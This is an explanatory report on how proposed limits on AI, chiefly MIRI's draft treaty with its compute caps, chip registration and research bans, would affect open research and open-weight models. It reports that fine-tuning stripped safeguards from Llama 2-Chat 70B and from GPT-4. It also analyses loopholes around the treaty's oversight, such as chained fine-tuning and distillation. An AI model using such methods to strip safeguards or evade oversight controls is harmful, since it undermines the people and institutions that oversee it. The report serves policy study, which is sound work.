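# Open research and open-weight models under proposed limits on AI: what the restrictions would and would not prohibit

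## What is released, what is restricted, and the two kinds of rule

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, for anyone to download. With the weights and the right software, people can run the model on their own machines and change it. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers that the company controls, and customers reach them through a website or a programming interface (an API). Meta's LLaMA of February 2023 was an early open-weight model. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu among the other companies that publish weights.

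Several proposals would limit how capable AI systems may become or who may obtain them. Here, a "containment regime" means any set of national or international rules with either aim. (It does not mean keeping a running program inside a sandbox.) Some of these regimes would leave AI research wholly or partly open. But publishing a new method is different from releasing a new model, and a rule can allow one and prohibit the other.

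### What a model consists of

A language model begins as an architecture, a design that sets how many layers of calculation the model has and how information passes between them. The design contains adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. Training code runs text, the training data, through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The final parameters are the weights. Developers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps. Post-training follows the first large training run, turning the text predictor into an assistant and teaching it to refuse some requests. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do a form of post-training called fine-tuning.

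A published architecture, like any other published method, gives other developers something to copy into their own models, but nothing to run. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a small addition to the standard design called a Canon layer. It mixes each token's internal vector h with those of the three tokens before it:

h′(t) = w₀⊙h(t) + w₁⊙h(t−1) + w₂⊙h(t−2) + w₃⊙h(t−3)

The w's are learned numbers, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and that line is most of the idea. In models with 8 billion parameters, it reached the same score on MMLU, a standard exam for language models, with about 30% fewer training tokens. Reading the line is free, but a single training run at that size took about 40,000 chip-hours on H200s, or roughly $100,000. Publishing a method therefore doesn't give anyone a trained model, though it can make the next model cheaper to train.

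Public training data lets outsiders search the text a model was trained on and lets other developers train on the same text. Public training code lets a team that also has the data and enough chips repeat the training run. *Instella* (2025), a report on a small open model, says that when a developer withholds the data and code, it becomes hard to reproduce the result, check whether test questions appeared in the training text, and study how the choice of data affects the model.

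The weights are the part of a release that people can use the same day. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, treats them as the most important part for governance because they hold the result of the expensive training run and let other people repurpose it.

### Open research, open weights and open source

Open research means freely publishing papers, methods, code and results, as distinct from publishing weights. Allen-Zhu, for example, trained 64 models from scratch. He published the recipes, code and results for all of them but the weights for only 16, so anyone who wants one of the other 48 has to train it again.

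Ergo is an example of an open-weight model. Amazon (2026) released it on 1 December 2026 for software engineering and other long office tasks. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, and its weights are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that the licence lets users run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, if they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy. The German news site KIberblick calls the terms generous but says the licence is not open source (*Amazon Ergo*, 2026).

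A fully open-source model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 16 billion parameters, whose developers released the data mixtures, the training code, the evaluation protocols and weights from every major stage of training. Models like this tend to be much smaller than Ergo, but they need not be much worse than other models of the same size. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a fully open model with 32 billion parameters scored within a few points of strong open-weight models on mathematics and code, though that comparison is a year old and was made by the model's own developers.

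People disagree about what counts as open source. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, counts Nvidia's Nemotron as open source, while Lambert places it partway along a spectrum because Nvidia releases much of the data but not all of it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which reports on an effort to build open search agents, applies a stricter standard. It excludes a model with a public training pipeline because that model started from someone else's weights, and the data behind those weights is not fully available. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. An exemption for "open-source AI" could therefore cover most of the models people download, or almost none of them, depending on which definition the drafters choose.

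### The acts that a rule can forbid

Taking a model from training to use involves six separate acts, and a rule can prohibit any of them without restricting the rest.

| Act | Who does it | What stays lawful if a rule forbids only this |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Developers with a great deal of computing power | Publishing, modifying and using models that already exist |
| Publishing a method | Researchers, in papers and code | Using the method in private; publishing weights without explaining them |
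| Publishing weights | The developer | Training the model, using it in-house, selling access to it |
| Hosting or redistributing weights | Platforms such as Hugging Face, and anyone who passes on a copy | Running a copy that one already has |
| Modifying weights | Anyone with a copy and some computing power | Running the model as its developer released it |
| Using a model | Everyone else | Training and publishing models, in principle |

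These categories overlap. Fine-tuning is both training and modification, so a limit on training has to specify how much fine-tuning counts. A model made by modifying published weights is a derivative, and anyone who uploads one is also publishing weights.

The acts also differ in how many people a rule would have to cover. Few organisations can train a model like Ergo, but once its weights are public, anyone with the hardware can modify it, and the developer's licence does little to restrain them. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, whose licence prohibited military use but whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

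### Capability caps and release controls

A capability cap forbids building a system above a stated level, regardless of who would hold it. A training-compute cap sets that level by the amount of computation used in training. A release control governs whether, when or to whom a developer may make an existing system available. It can ban release or instead require structured access, in which people use the model through an interface that its operator can monitor and withdraw.

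Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, draw this line explicitly. They argue that the usual debate over open and closed models mixes up how capable a system may become with who may obtain a given capability. Their answer has two boundaries:

C ≤ C_max  and  X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

C is the system's capability, and C_max is the ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system. X is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the system anonymously), and B is the widest access allowed. B shrinks as capability, autonomy (A) and the stakes of the field of use (D) rise, and it reaches zero at C_max. It can increase with S, an indicator of usage and demonstrated safety. The formulas separate the question of whether a system may be built or deployed from the question of how widely it may be released. An agency could not apply them as they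 stand, because Toh and Jain put no numbers on any of these quantities and describe their curves as illustrative.

They also argue that neither boundary is enough alone. A ceiling alone would leave every capability below it available to everyone, including some that are dangerous in the hands of a few people, while access rules alone would let vetted users operate systems that nobody should operate. A regime with both kinds of rule would therefore restrict access to some systems well below its ceiling, even if it is described as limiting "only" the most powerful ones.

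Suppose a company builds a coding agent that is well under the cap but can work for long periods with authority to act on outside systems. Toh and Jain's criteria push such a system towards the most restricted of their three tiers because of its autonomy, whatever its capability scores. In that tier, the public may not download the weights, but the company may still train the agent, use it and sell supervised access. The rule would therefore have little effect on a company that makes its money from API sales. A university group could also build the agent, but the rule would defeat the project's purpose if that purpose was to publish the weights.

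The opposite case is a published model that nobody could lawfully train any more. In October 2026 the open Marin project was training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token, on 18 trillion tokens, according to *Project Greenhouse*. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose that Marin publishes the weights and a country afterwards caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP. No one there could lawfully repeat the run, though reading the recipe would still be legal. The many people who already had copies of the weights could still run the model under a cap that covers only training, but not under Toh and Jain's ceiling, which covers deployment as well as building.

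### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or shut the model down. Toh and Jain point out that the developer loses each of these powers over any copy that someone has downloaded, and Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Hugging Face can delete the model's page, but this only stops new downloads from that page and doesn't affect copies people already have.

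Releasing a model's weights can weaken its safeguards. Mistral, the French developer, says that its open-weight Large 4 refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on average across three tests. It also warns that the protections on its API do not carry over automatically when customers host the model themselves, according to a Russian news report (*Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026)). Refusal behavior learned in training stays in the released weights, but the recipient can remove it with further training. Toh and Jain cite a 2023 experiment that did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

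None of this makes a closed model safe. Toh and Jain cite researchers who stripped the protections from GPT-4 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning interface, and they concede that weights leak. But a provider can detect an attack made through its interface and close the attacker's account, which it cannot do when someone modifies a public copy.

A published paper can't be recalled either, but its readers need to find chips, data and money before they can build a model. A rule on training can still apply to them at that stage.

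### What open weights are good for

Users want open weights largely for the permanence that worries regulators. According to the same Russian report, the United States temporarily restricted distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June 2026, which raised demand for European models outside American export control. A customer who already has the weights does not depend on permission from a foreign company or its government. Amazon's stated reasons for releasing Ergo are that customers want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data.

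Anyone may download Ergo, but running even its smallest version takes at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. The rector of the United Nations University makes the general point in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) that an openly licensed system can still be out of reach for most people because they lack the data, computing power and expertise.

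Open weights also help with independent audits and safety research. Outsiders can examine a model's internal activity, or fine-tune it to see how its safeguards fail, without asking its developer for access. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) collects examples that use the institute's own Olmo models. In one, researchers at Arb Research and several universities showed that paraphrased copies of exam questions in the training data can make progress look larger than it is. In another, a team from Northeastern and Johns Hopkins studied demographic bias in clinical uses. Ai2 has an obvious interest in promoting openness, but the examples are concrete. They also involve fully open models, not just open weights. The Arb study needed the training data and intermediate checkpoints, so a law that protected open weights but let developers keep everything else secret would not protect this kind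 of work.

Another argument for open weights is competition. Even Toh and Jain, who want frontier weights kept off the internet, grant that open weights reduce dependence on a few providers and lower the barriers for new firms. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by only about four months, so they are a real alternative for many jobs. The economic value of this is much less clear. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so they relied on estimates for open science and open-source software, although most open-source software needs much less hardware than four GB300s.

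## Limits on training and the open models they would reach

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a treaty that would cap training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of its fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that bans large training runs, registers the chips needed for them and restricts some AI research, possibly for decades. An agency called the Coalition Technical Body would run the system, and either the United States or China could veto its decisions.

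The treaty is only an example. Scher and colleagues call its numbers their best guesses and concede that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it. But the numbers let readers work out what would happen to a particular open model. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, repeats the thresholds.

### The training thresholds

Articles II and IV set the limits, which depend on whether a developer is training a new model from scratch or further training an existing one.

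| Computation in one run | New model, trained from scratch | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report, no approval | No report, no approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

A "training run" includes anything that adjusts a model's parameters, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, even if the developer is just resuming the original run. The total is either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower it by using less precise arithmetic.

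A government must report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts and include all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. The agency can ask for copies of the model at any stage and can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities.

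A fully open developer such as Ai2 already publishes most of what the report would have to contain. A company that releases weights but keeps its data secret would have to show that data to the agency's staff, under supervision and with protections against copying. The inspections would probably be hardest on small groups, since a university lab that trains one mid-sized model a year would need two governments to send inspectors.

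The agency can also grant carve-outs for activities it considers safe, and Article IV names safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out can allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or make approval the default for a smaller one. There is no carve-out for open models or for academic work in general, though the agency's director could propose one.

### Which new models a developer could still train

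The rule of thumb behind the earlier figure for Marin's run is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

It takes about two operations per parameter to run a token through the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Here is what the formula gives for four hypothetical models that use all their parameters on every token:

| Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Under the MIRI draft |
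|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²¹ | Free |
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| 8 billion | 20 trillion | 9.6 × 10²³ | Needs approval, just under the ban |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

The 70-billion-parameter model exceeds the limit by a factor of six. Marin's open training run, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would also exceed it.

These projects are not enormous by industry standards. A separate MIRI post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, puts the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run at around a million dollars. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are open-weight models, and the ban would prohibit training either of them again. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the threshold as of mid-2025. The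 ban would therefore stop the next generation of mid-sized open models as well as the next GPT or Claude.

Because the cap applies to parameters multiplied by tokens, a developer can trade one for the other. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table stays legal with ten times the training data of the 7-billion one. A cap would push open developers towards small models trained on a lot of text, which are easy to download and can run on modest hardware. Developers are already moving in this direction. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models' sizes with the size that a standard formula recommends for their training budget, and found the ratio falling by about 42% a year. But more data cannot always make up for a smaller model. Ruiloba Portilla cites research that found a minimum size below which a model never learns the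 rare, complicated tasks in its data, however much data it gets.

### Models whose weights are already public

Scher and colleagues don't propose withdrawing models that have already been published. In their notes on Article IV, they write that preventing people from using these models is not feasible because many weights "will have been openly released", but they think preventing large modifications is feasible. MIRI confirms in its post on the thresholds that people could keep using any model from before the agreement, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

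The limit on modifications is fairly high. Mistral's open-weight Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so each token of further training takes about 6 × 49 billion, or 2.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Someone could train it on roughly 34 billion tokens before having to report it and on roughly 340 billion before reaching the ban. Few companies that want to adapt a model to their own documents have close to 34 billion tokens of text. Reinforcement learning would reach both thresholds sooner if the agency counts the computation the model uses to generate practice attempts, many of which contribute little to the final weights.

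Removing a model's safeguards, the modification that worries regulators most, takes much less computing than this. The researchers who removed them from Llama 2-Chat 70B spent under $200 on computing. At a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP, $200 buys about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a fiftieth of the reporting threshold. The treaty would therefore do nothing to stop people from removing the refusals from a published model. MIRI wants the treaty to prevent the creation of a much more capable system, and removing refusals doesn't make a model much more capable.

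A bigger problem for MIRI's purpose is that Articles II and IV set limits for each run, with no rule for adding runs together. Suppose one group trains Large 4 on 30 billion tokens, which is below the reporting line, and publishes the result. A second group downloads that derivative and does the same, then a third. By the twelfth group, the model has had more than 10²³ FLOP of further training, and nobody has reported anything. The agency might treat this as one run if the groups planned it together, but people who work with open models normally build on each other's derivatives without such a plan. A cumulative limit would need a record of which model each derivative came from and how much computing each step used.

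### Where the chips may be

The training limits would be hard to enforce if anyone could assemble a large cluster in private. Article V therefore requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared facility that is open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to a well-funded university lab's cluster. Smaller sets of chips can stay where they are, as long as nobody links them up or uses them for banned training.

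Scher and colleagues chose this size to fit the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s, running at 8-bit precision and half their top speed, would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Few people would wait two years for an illegal model. But the limit on modifying existing models is a tenth as high, and the same undeclared cluster would reach it in 73 days. The chip rule therefore hinders training a banned new model much more than making a banned modification to an existing one. MIRI also admits that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably.

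The rule affects even people who only run models. A cluster also counts as over the limit if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. The weights of a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, the size of Amazon's Ergo, take up 2,200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. At 8 bits they take up 1,100, which leaves little room for the additional memory used while the model runs. The owner of a larger cluster could still run the 16-bit version, but only in a declared facility.

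Scher and colleagues don't consider this a great burden, because owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. That seems right for an ordinary business, but it's less convincing for customers who want open weights so that no foreign government can cut them off. Under Article VII, the agency could restrict how the chips in a declared facility operate, and if it couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off. The customer would still have the weights, but could run them on those chips only as long as an agency that answers to Washington and Beijing allowed it.

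### Whether the treaty controls publication

None of the fifteen articles specifically regulates the publication of weights. Article I comes closest, since it prohibits deploying superintelligence as well as developing it, and publishing a superintelligence's weights would presumably count as deployment. But Article II defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A model could be far more capable than any public model today without meeting that definition.

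Article VIII bans the publication of prohibited research, which mainly covers papers and code. Article XIII lets the agency test models from approved training runs to learn whether the thresholds need changing, but models don't have to pass a test to be released. An appendix of steps that governments could take today, before any treaty, explicitly mentions open weights. One step is for the United States to work with China on standards for open-weight models and on evaluations, to reduce the risk of biological and similar weapons.

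A developer with approval to train a 7-billion-parameter model could therefore publish it. The inspectors might still use their power over training to influence publication. Article IV does not list acceptable reasons for refusing a run, so an inspector who disliked the plan to release the weights could refuse to sign, and the developer would have no obvious rule to appeal to.

The gap is wider for models that closed developers trained before the treaty. Suppose a company trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, and has only sold access to it. After the treaty takes effect, nobody may train another like it, but Articles IV and V would not stop the company from publishing the weights. The company might also have less reason to guard them if it could no longer build a successor. The agency has the power to elaborate on what counts as a dangerous AI activity, so it might try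 to close this gap later. Under the current draft, the strongest model that people could lawfully download might be released years after the ban on training takes effect.

MIRI has a reason to care less about this than a regulator worried about misuse would. In November 2025 it described frontier models as not yet dangerous "in the relevant sense", meaning in ways that could lead to human extinction. If that's right, whether anyone trains a stronger model matters more than who holds the existing ones. But this argument depends on when the treaty starts. Scher and colleagues write that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. They have already conceded that controlling use isn't feasible for a model with public weights.

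### How other proposals draw the line

The MIRI draft bases its limits on computation, but other proposals start from what a system can do. In October 2025, as Scher and colleagues report, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The statement sets no threshold that an open developer could check a project against. Whether the ban would cover a 70-billion-parameter open model depends on how a government turned it into law, and the MIRI draft is one attempt to do that.

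According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that people should never develop AI beyond certain levels of capability, which implies an agreement with no provision for ending. In the short run, a permanent ceiling needn't hurt open developers more than a temporary one set at the same level. But it removes the prospect that open models might one day catch up with whatever closed developers are then allowed to build.

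Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, mostly assumes a compute cap like MIRI's, agreed to by China and the members of NATO, but also sketches direct limits on capability. An agreement could prohibit systems that can copy themselves without help, do a large share of today's intellectual work or carry out cyberattacks at some stated level. These limits resemble the policies that AI companies already apply to their own models. Finke thinks they might never need relaxing, because they would prohibit dangerous capabilities directly instead of relying on a rough substitute. But nobody has yet specified the levels in a way that would prevent cheating.

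Open weights make a capability limit harder to apply. A company that tests a closed model and finds it just below the limit can keep checking as it adds tools or further training. A published model might also be below the limit at release, then exceed it when a stranger fine-tunes it or connects it to better software. Someone then has to decide whether the original developer broke the rule. A compute cap mostly avoids this problem, because later users can't change how much compute the original training run used.

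Another option is to slow development without setting a ceiling. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A slower pace alone wouldn't determine which weights a developer may train or publish. If only the leading companies slowed down, open developers would have more time to catch up, whereas a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone would have roughly the opposite effect.

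### Why the drafters count computation

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. A rule about release can rely on tests of the finished model, but a cap meant to prevent a model from being built has to apply before there is anything to test.

MIRI gives several reasons why computation is the best available substitute. More computation generally produces a more capable model. A developer can estimate the total before starting, so it is hard to break the limit by accident, and outsiders can check the total by monitoring chips. Cost also rises fairly directly with computation.

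The amount of computation used to train a model doesn't show at what point it becomes dangerous. Developers have formulas, called scaling laws, that predict how a model's error in guessing text will fall as they spend more computation. But a lower error doesn't reliably indicate how well the model can design a weapon or do AI research. The predictions also depend on training methods and data quality staying fixed. MIRI admits that its cap is "a gamble" that 10²⁴ FLOP would not be enough for superintelligence with the methods and data available when the treaty begins.

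For open developers, a lot depends on whether the cap needs to be as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies have trained models with far more than that without causing a global catastrophe, so one could argue for a cap of 10²⁶. That would allow every example in this section except the hypothetical company's successor to its largest model. The 70-billion-parameter model would use about a sixteenth of the permitted compute. MIRI replies that the treaty might be a year or two away, and that by then better methods will achieve more with each operation. It also thinks that frontier models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities. These are good reasons to put the cap somewhere below the frontier, but not for choosing 10²⁴ in particular, and MIRI says that it isn't tied to the number. It acknowledges that a cap set too low would waste "a huge amount of value", and much of that loss would fall on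 people who could have trained or used mid-sized open models safely.

### Distillation and computation at run time

A developer can also get a stronger model without a bigger training run, for example by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Article II counts the compute used to adjust the small model's parameters. Running the large model to generate the outputs isn't training, so it doesn't seem to add to the total. Any strong model that is already public could serve as the large model without anyone's permission. The small model, as a new model, could be trained with up to 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times what the treaty allows for modifying the large one. The agency would have some control over distillation above 10²² FLOP, because its list of approved techniques covers methods of generating data, but it would have none below that threshold.

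Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote as a fellow at MIRI but not on its behalf, looked at a repeated version of this idea. A model thinks for a long time about hard problems, and its developer trains a new model of the same size on the best answers. The new model then produces the training answers for its successor. The data can't show whether companies are already doing this at scale, but the answers are getting much cheaper to produce. The cost of reaching a given score on one standard set of tests has fallen by a median factor of about 73 a year. That estimate is shaky, since another way of averaging gives 32,000, which drops to 27 without one group of results that has an odd starting point. Even if the factor is 27, a developer who can't afford to generate the answers this year may well be able to next year.

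The other way around the cap is to use more computation when running the model. A "reasoning" model works through a problem in a long chain of text before answering, and it tends to do better when it can write more. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a rapid shift to this kind of computing would "derail" governance based on training thresholds. Another version of the paper, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says only that the shift could "potentially undermine" such measures.

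The evidence that Ruiloba Portilla collected favours the milder version. On a set of difficult science questions, models reached a score of 70% with about 111,000 tokens of output, while models with a tenth of the training computation needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, though a factor of 14 is closer to 1.2. Both figures fall within the range of one to two that earlier researchers had estimated. Running a model longer can therefore make up for a tenfold cut in training, but every question then takes much more computation to answer.

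In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, the gains from extra thinking shrank as the models wrote more, and eventually stopped. Extra thinking also helped larger models more on hard problems. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models make a good comparison because they came out together and the larger had about nine times the training computation. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on an easier test of customer-service tasks. A model trained just under the cap could therefore catch up with bigger models on routine work while staying well behind on the problems that worry MIRI most. On most of the tests, however, the point at which extra thinking stops helping has been rising, so this limit gives less protection than it did.

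Ord's papers also conclude that heavy use of computing at run time would make open weights less important. If a model does its best work only after writing a million tokens, people who download the weights can't get that performance unless they can pay for the computing. The MIRI draft's chip limit, meant to prevent secret training, would also restrict how much anyone could get out of a published model in private. The owner of an undeclared cluster could run an old open model for as long as it takes to get an answer, but only on 16 H100s. Someone who wanted thousands of copies working at once would have to use a declared facility.

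### Raising or ending a cap

The MIRI draft has no expiry date. The technical agency can change the thresholds, subject to a veto by the United States or China, and its director can make an urgent change alone for up to thirty days. An open developer could therefore plan a lawful training run, only for the limit to drop before the run starts. A country can leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it has to give up its declared clusters or destroy them.

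Finke looked at how earlier treaties on weapons and the environment end and found none with specific criteria for deciding that the treaty had achieved its purpose. They mostly set time limits or allow countries to leave. Finke proposes that an AI agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap in steps. If the signatories couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw after "extraordinary events" with only four months' notice, about the time the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken. The short notice is meant to let signatories respond if a country outside the agreement starts building.

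A time-limited treaty would be better for open developers than one of unlimited length, because a group that can't train its next model this year would know when the limit will be reconsidered. But Finke notes that under time limits in general, companies that expect the limit to lapse can use the waiting period to prepare to race.

Open weights also make it riskier to raise a cap in steps, because lowering the cap won't bring back weights that a developer published in the meantime. A cautious organisation would have to treat every increase as permanent for open models, and might reasonably demand more evidence before allowing one. Or it could raise the cap only for developers who agree not to publish their weights.

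Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait for "strong misuse and proliferation controls" and for a single, globally monitored project to develop advanced AI before ending a cap. Finke assumes that everyone outside such a project would stay under the original limits. In that case, the cap would end only for that project, and an open group that had waited for years would still not be allowed to train the 70-billion-parameter model.

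## Papers, code and methods under a training limit

Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier table, but a researcher might still want to publish a way to train one with less compute. A government could in principle ban the training run and allow the paper. MIRI doesn't think that would work for long, so its draft treaty restricts some AI research as well. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

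### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the draft restricts improvements in training that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation needed to build it. It also covers decentralised training, which spreads one training run across many sites, if the method would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Its other restrictions concern the design and manufacture of AI chips.

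A research division within the treaty's agency would classify this work as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Governments would have to stop prohibited research and could not assist it in any way. The article's examples of assistance include funding, hosting, teaching and publishing, so universities could not teach a prohibited method and researchers could not post it online.

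The draft doesn't settle whether researchers could freely publish controlled work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up paper from MIRI, lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including registering research plans in advance and reviewing papers before publication. With both in place, researchers might still publish controlled work, but only after officials had seen the plan and the manuscript.

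The training rules also restrict methods. In a run large enough to need approval, inspectors would treat a novel technique as evidence of restricted research. So someone could lawfully publish a harmless new method but not try it in such a run until the agency added it to its approved list.

The draft exempts and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for particular tasks, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities.

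*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a broader version. It restricts any improvement to frontier training methods that would raise capability or efficiency, however small. It also covers all decentralised training methods, methods designed for consumer hardware, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. The treaty's article on research has no exemption for applications. The head of the agency could use the thirty-day emergency power to move the boundary of restricted research, so a paper could become restricted between its submission to a conference and its presentation there.

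### Secrecy and enforcement

The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under the act, all data on making or using atomic weapons, or on producing fissionable material, was secret unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. This doctrine is called "born secret" because even a private researcher's idea is secret from the moment it exists. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

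In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called the doctrine relatively extreme and particularly controversial. He cited it only to show that bans on research have some precedent. It isn't a close fit for AI because, as Scher pointed out, governments own nuclear weapons while private companies develop AI. Scher and colleagues also admit that the know-how they want to restrict is already spread across the private sector.

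Article IX, which covers enforcement, borrows something from nuclear secrecy. Each country would need a secure system for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries", so a student who stumbled on a far cheaper way to train models would presumably have to report it instead of posting it. Each country would also need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The book site's version of *Article IX* adds monitoring of researchers' whereabouts.

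Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the relevant work. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. In his follow-up paper, Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. The figure also depends on people doing the research, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time a treaty takes effect. A small model that can do research on a home computer would be much harder to find than a person.

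In his talk, Scher said that verifying the research ban is one of the plan's weak points. Many experiments need so few chips that nobody could reliably detect them. But published papers are easy to find, and Scher suggests that inspectors could monitor public AI research much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors the nuclear literature. The ban would therefore be easiest to enforce against people who work in the open and hardest to enforce against secret state laboratories, which rival governments would worry about most.

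### How better methods weaken a cap

MIRI wants these restrictions because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the usual model of this:

C = A × T

C is an index of capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. If A grows by a factor of g each year, the computation needed for a fixed capability shrinks by the same factor. The time it takes to fall from T₀ to T₁ is then

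years = log(T₀ / T₁) / log(g)

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the cap is 10²⁴. The cap prevents anyone from building it now, but only until the requirement falls a hundredfold.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 6.2 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 |

MIRI's draft uses the threefold rate, which comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of historical models. In *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) reports that published estimates range from 3 to 60. The lowest rate in the table comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the gains between 2012 and 2023. They also cite a critic who thinks the study behind the threefold rate may have overstated the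 total gain by about a factor of ten. The estimates differ so much that nobody can say whether a cap would provide one extra year or six.

The number of chips needed also falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at the threefold rate, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. To keep giving the same assurance, the draft's limit of 16 H100s for undeclared clusters would have to fall below one H100 in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, but they think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

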